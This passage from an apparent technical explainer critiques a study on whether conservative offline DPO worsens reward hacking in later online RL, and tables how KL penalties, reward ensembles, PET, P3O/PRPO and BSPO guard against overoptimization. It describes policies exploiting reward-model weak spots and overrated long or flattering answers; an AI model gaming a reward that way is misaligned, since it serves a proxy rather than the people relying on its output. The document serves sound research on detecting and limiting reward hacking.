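Checking each token separately can also let very unlikely phrases through. A network's predicted probabilities are never exactly zero, so the check needs a cutoff above zero. With a cutoff of 1 percent, a ten-token phrase could have a probability of only 10^−20 in the data and still count as supported.

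### Can a conservative start make later training worse?

Developers sometimes train a policy on fixed preference data and then continue with reinforcement learning. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) argue that staying closer to the reference policy in the offline stage can cause more reward hacking in the online stage. They trained Qwen3-14B with DPO at three values of β, then trained each version further against the average score of three smaller reward models. The online tasks were grade-school math problems, so the share of correct final answers served as the true reward.

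To measure damage, they divided the proxy and true rewards by their starting values, subtracted the scaled true reward from the scaled proxy, and added up the positive differences over training.

| Offline β | Damage during online training | Average disagreement among the reward models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.310 | 31.1 | 1.80 |
| 1.000 | 43.0 | 2.03 |
| 2.379 | 145.8 | 2.09 |

The damage rises with β, but three results are very little evidence of a trend. Even if β had no effect, they would come out in increasing order one time in six, so the reported p-value below 0.05 can't be right. Sahoo and colleagues don't report repeated runs with different random seeds, although they recommend at least three for replications. Their fitted curve has three free parameters, so it passes exactly through the three points, as they acknowledge.

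The experiment also made the penalty in the online stage proportional to the offline β, so the most conservative version differed in its second stage as well as its starting point. Nobody can tell from these runs which difference mattered.

The damage measure is doubtful too. The difference between the rescaled rewards was negative for most of training, so the proxy had usually risen less than the true reward in relative terms. In the run with the lowest β, the difference fell to about −3 million. Dividing by a starting value very close to zero could produce such a number. For example, if the model got none of the first problems right, almost any later success would look enormous.

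Sahoo and colleagues propose that a high β makes the policy's answers less varied, which pushes the policy toward weak spots in the reward models. But the measured variety was almost the same in all three versions (entropy of 0.81 to 0.82), and it rose slightly during online training in the most conservative version. In their appendix proof, they also conclude that entropy increases with β, the opposite of the proposition the proof is meant to support.

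A conservative start could still do harm for a simpler reason, which is that the policy learns less from people before online training against the flawed reward model begins. Suppose the human comparisons correctly imply that an honest answer is worth 1 more than one that exploits the online reward model. DPO multiplies the odds in favor of the honest answer by 25 at a β of 0.310, but by only 1.5 at a β of 2.379. Testing this explanation would require many values of β, several seeds for each, and the same online penalty throughout.

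### What each hedge needs and misses

The experiments used different models, judges and tuning, so they don't give an overall ranking, but they do show what each method depends on. The drawbacks in the table are based on both measured results and inferences from how each method works.

| Method | What it needs | Cost in lost improvement | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | A reference policy and a suitable β | Holds back good answers that the reference rarely gives; a β strong enough to stop overoptimization can lower the true score considerably | Overrated answers that the reference often gives, such as long or flattering ones |
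| Reward ensemble | Several reward models, preferably with different pretraining | Undervalues good answers on which the models disagree | Errors that all the models share |
| Ensemble with a weak KL penalty | Both of the above, with a strength for each | Almost none in Coste and colleagues' tests | Shared errors about common answers |
| PET | Human comparisons, baseline answers and an adversarial training stage | Can undervalue good answers that the comparisons say little about | Systematic errors in the labels, and overrated answers too rare to appear among the samples |
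| P3O and PRPO | A preference or reward model that keeps changing during training, and a well-covered opponent | Lost to a method without pessimism when the judge favored long answers | Wrong preferences that the comparisons clearly support |
| BSPO | A model of the reward data's next tokens, and a cutoff | Rules out any good answer that needs an unsupported token | Wrong scores for familiar text, and odd combinations of familiar tokens |
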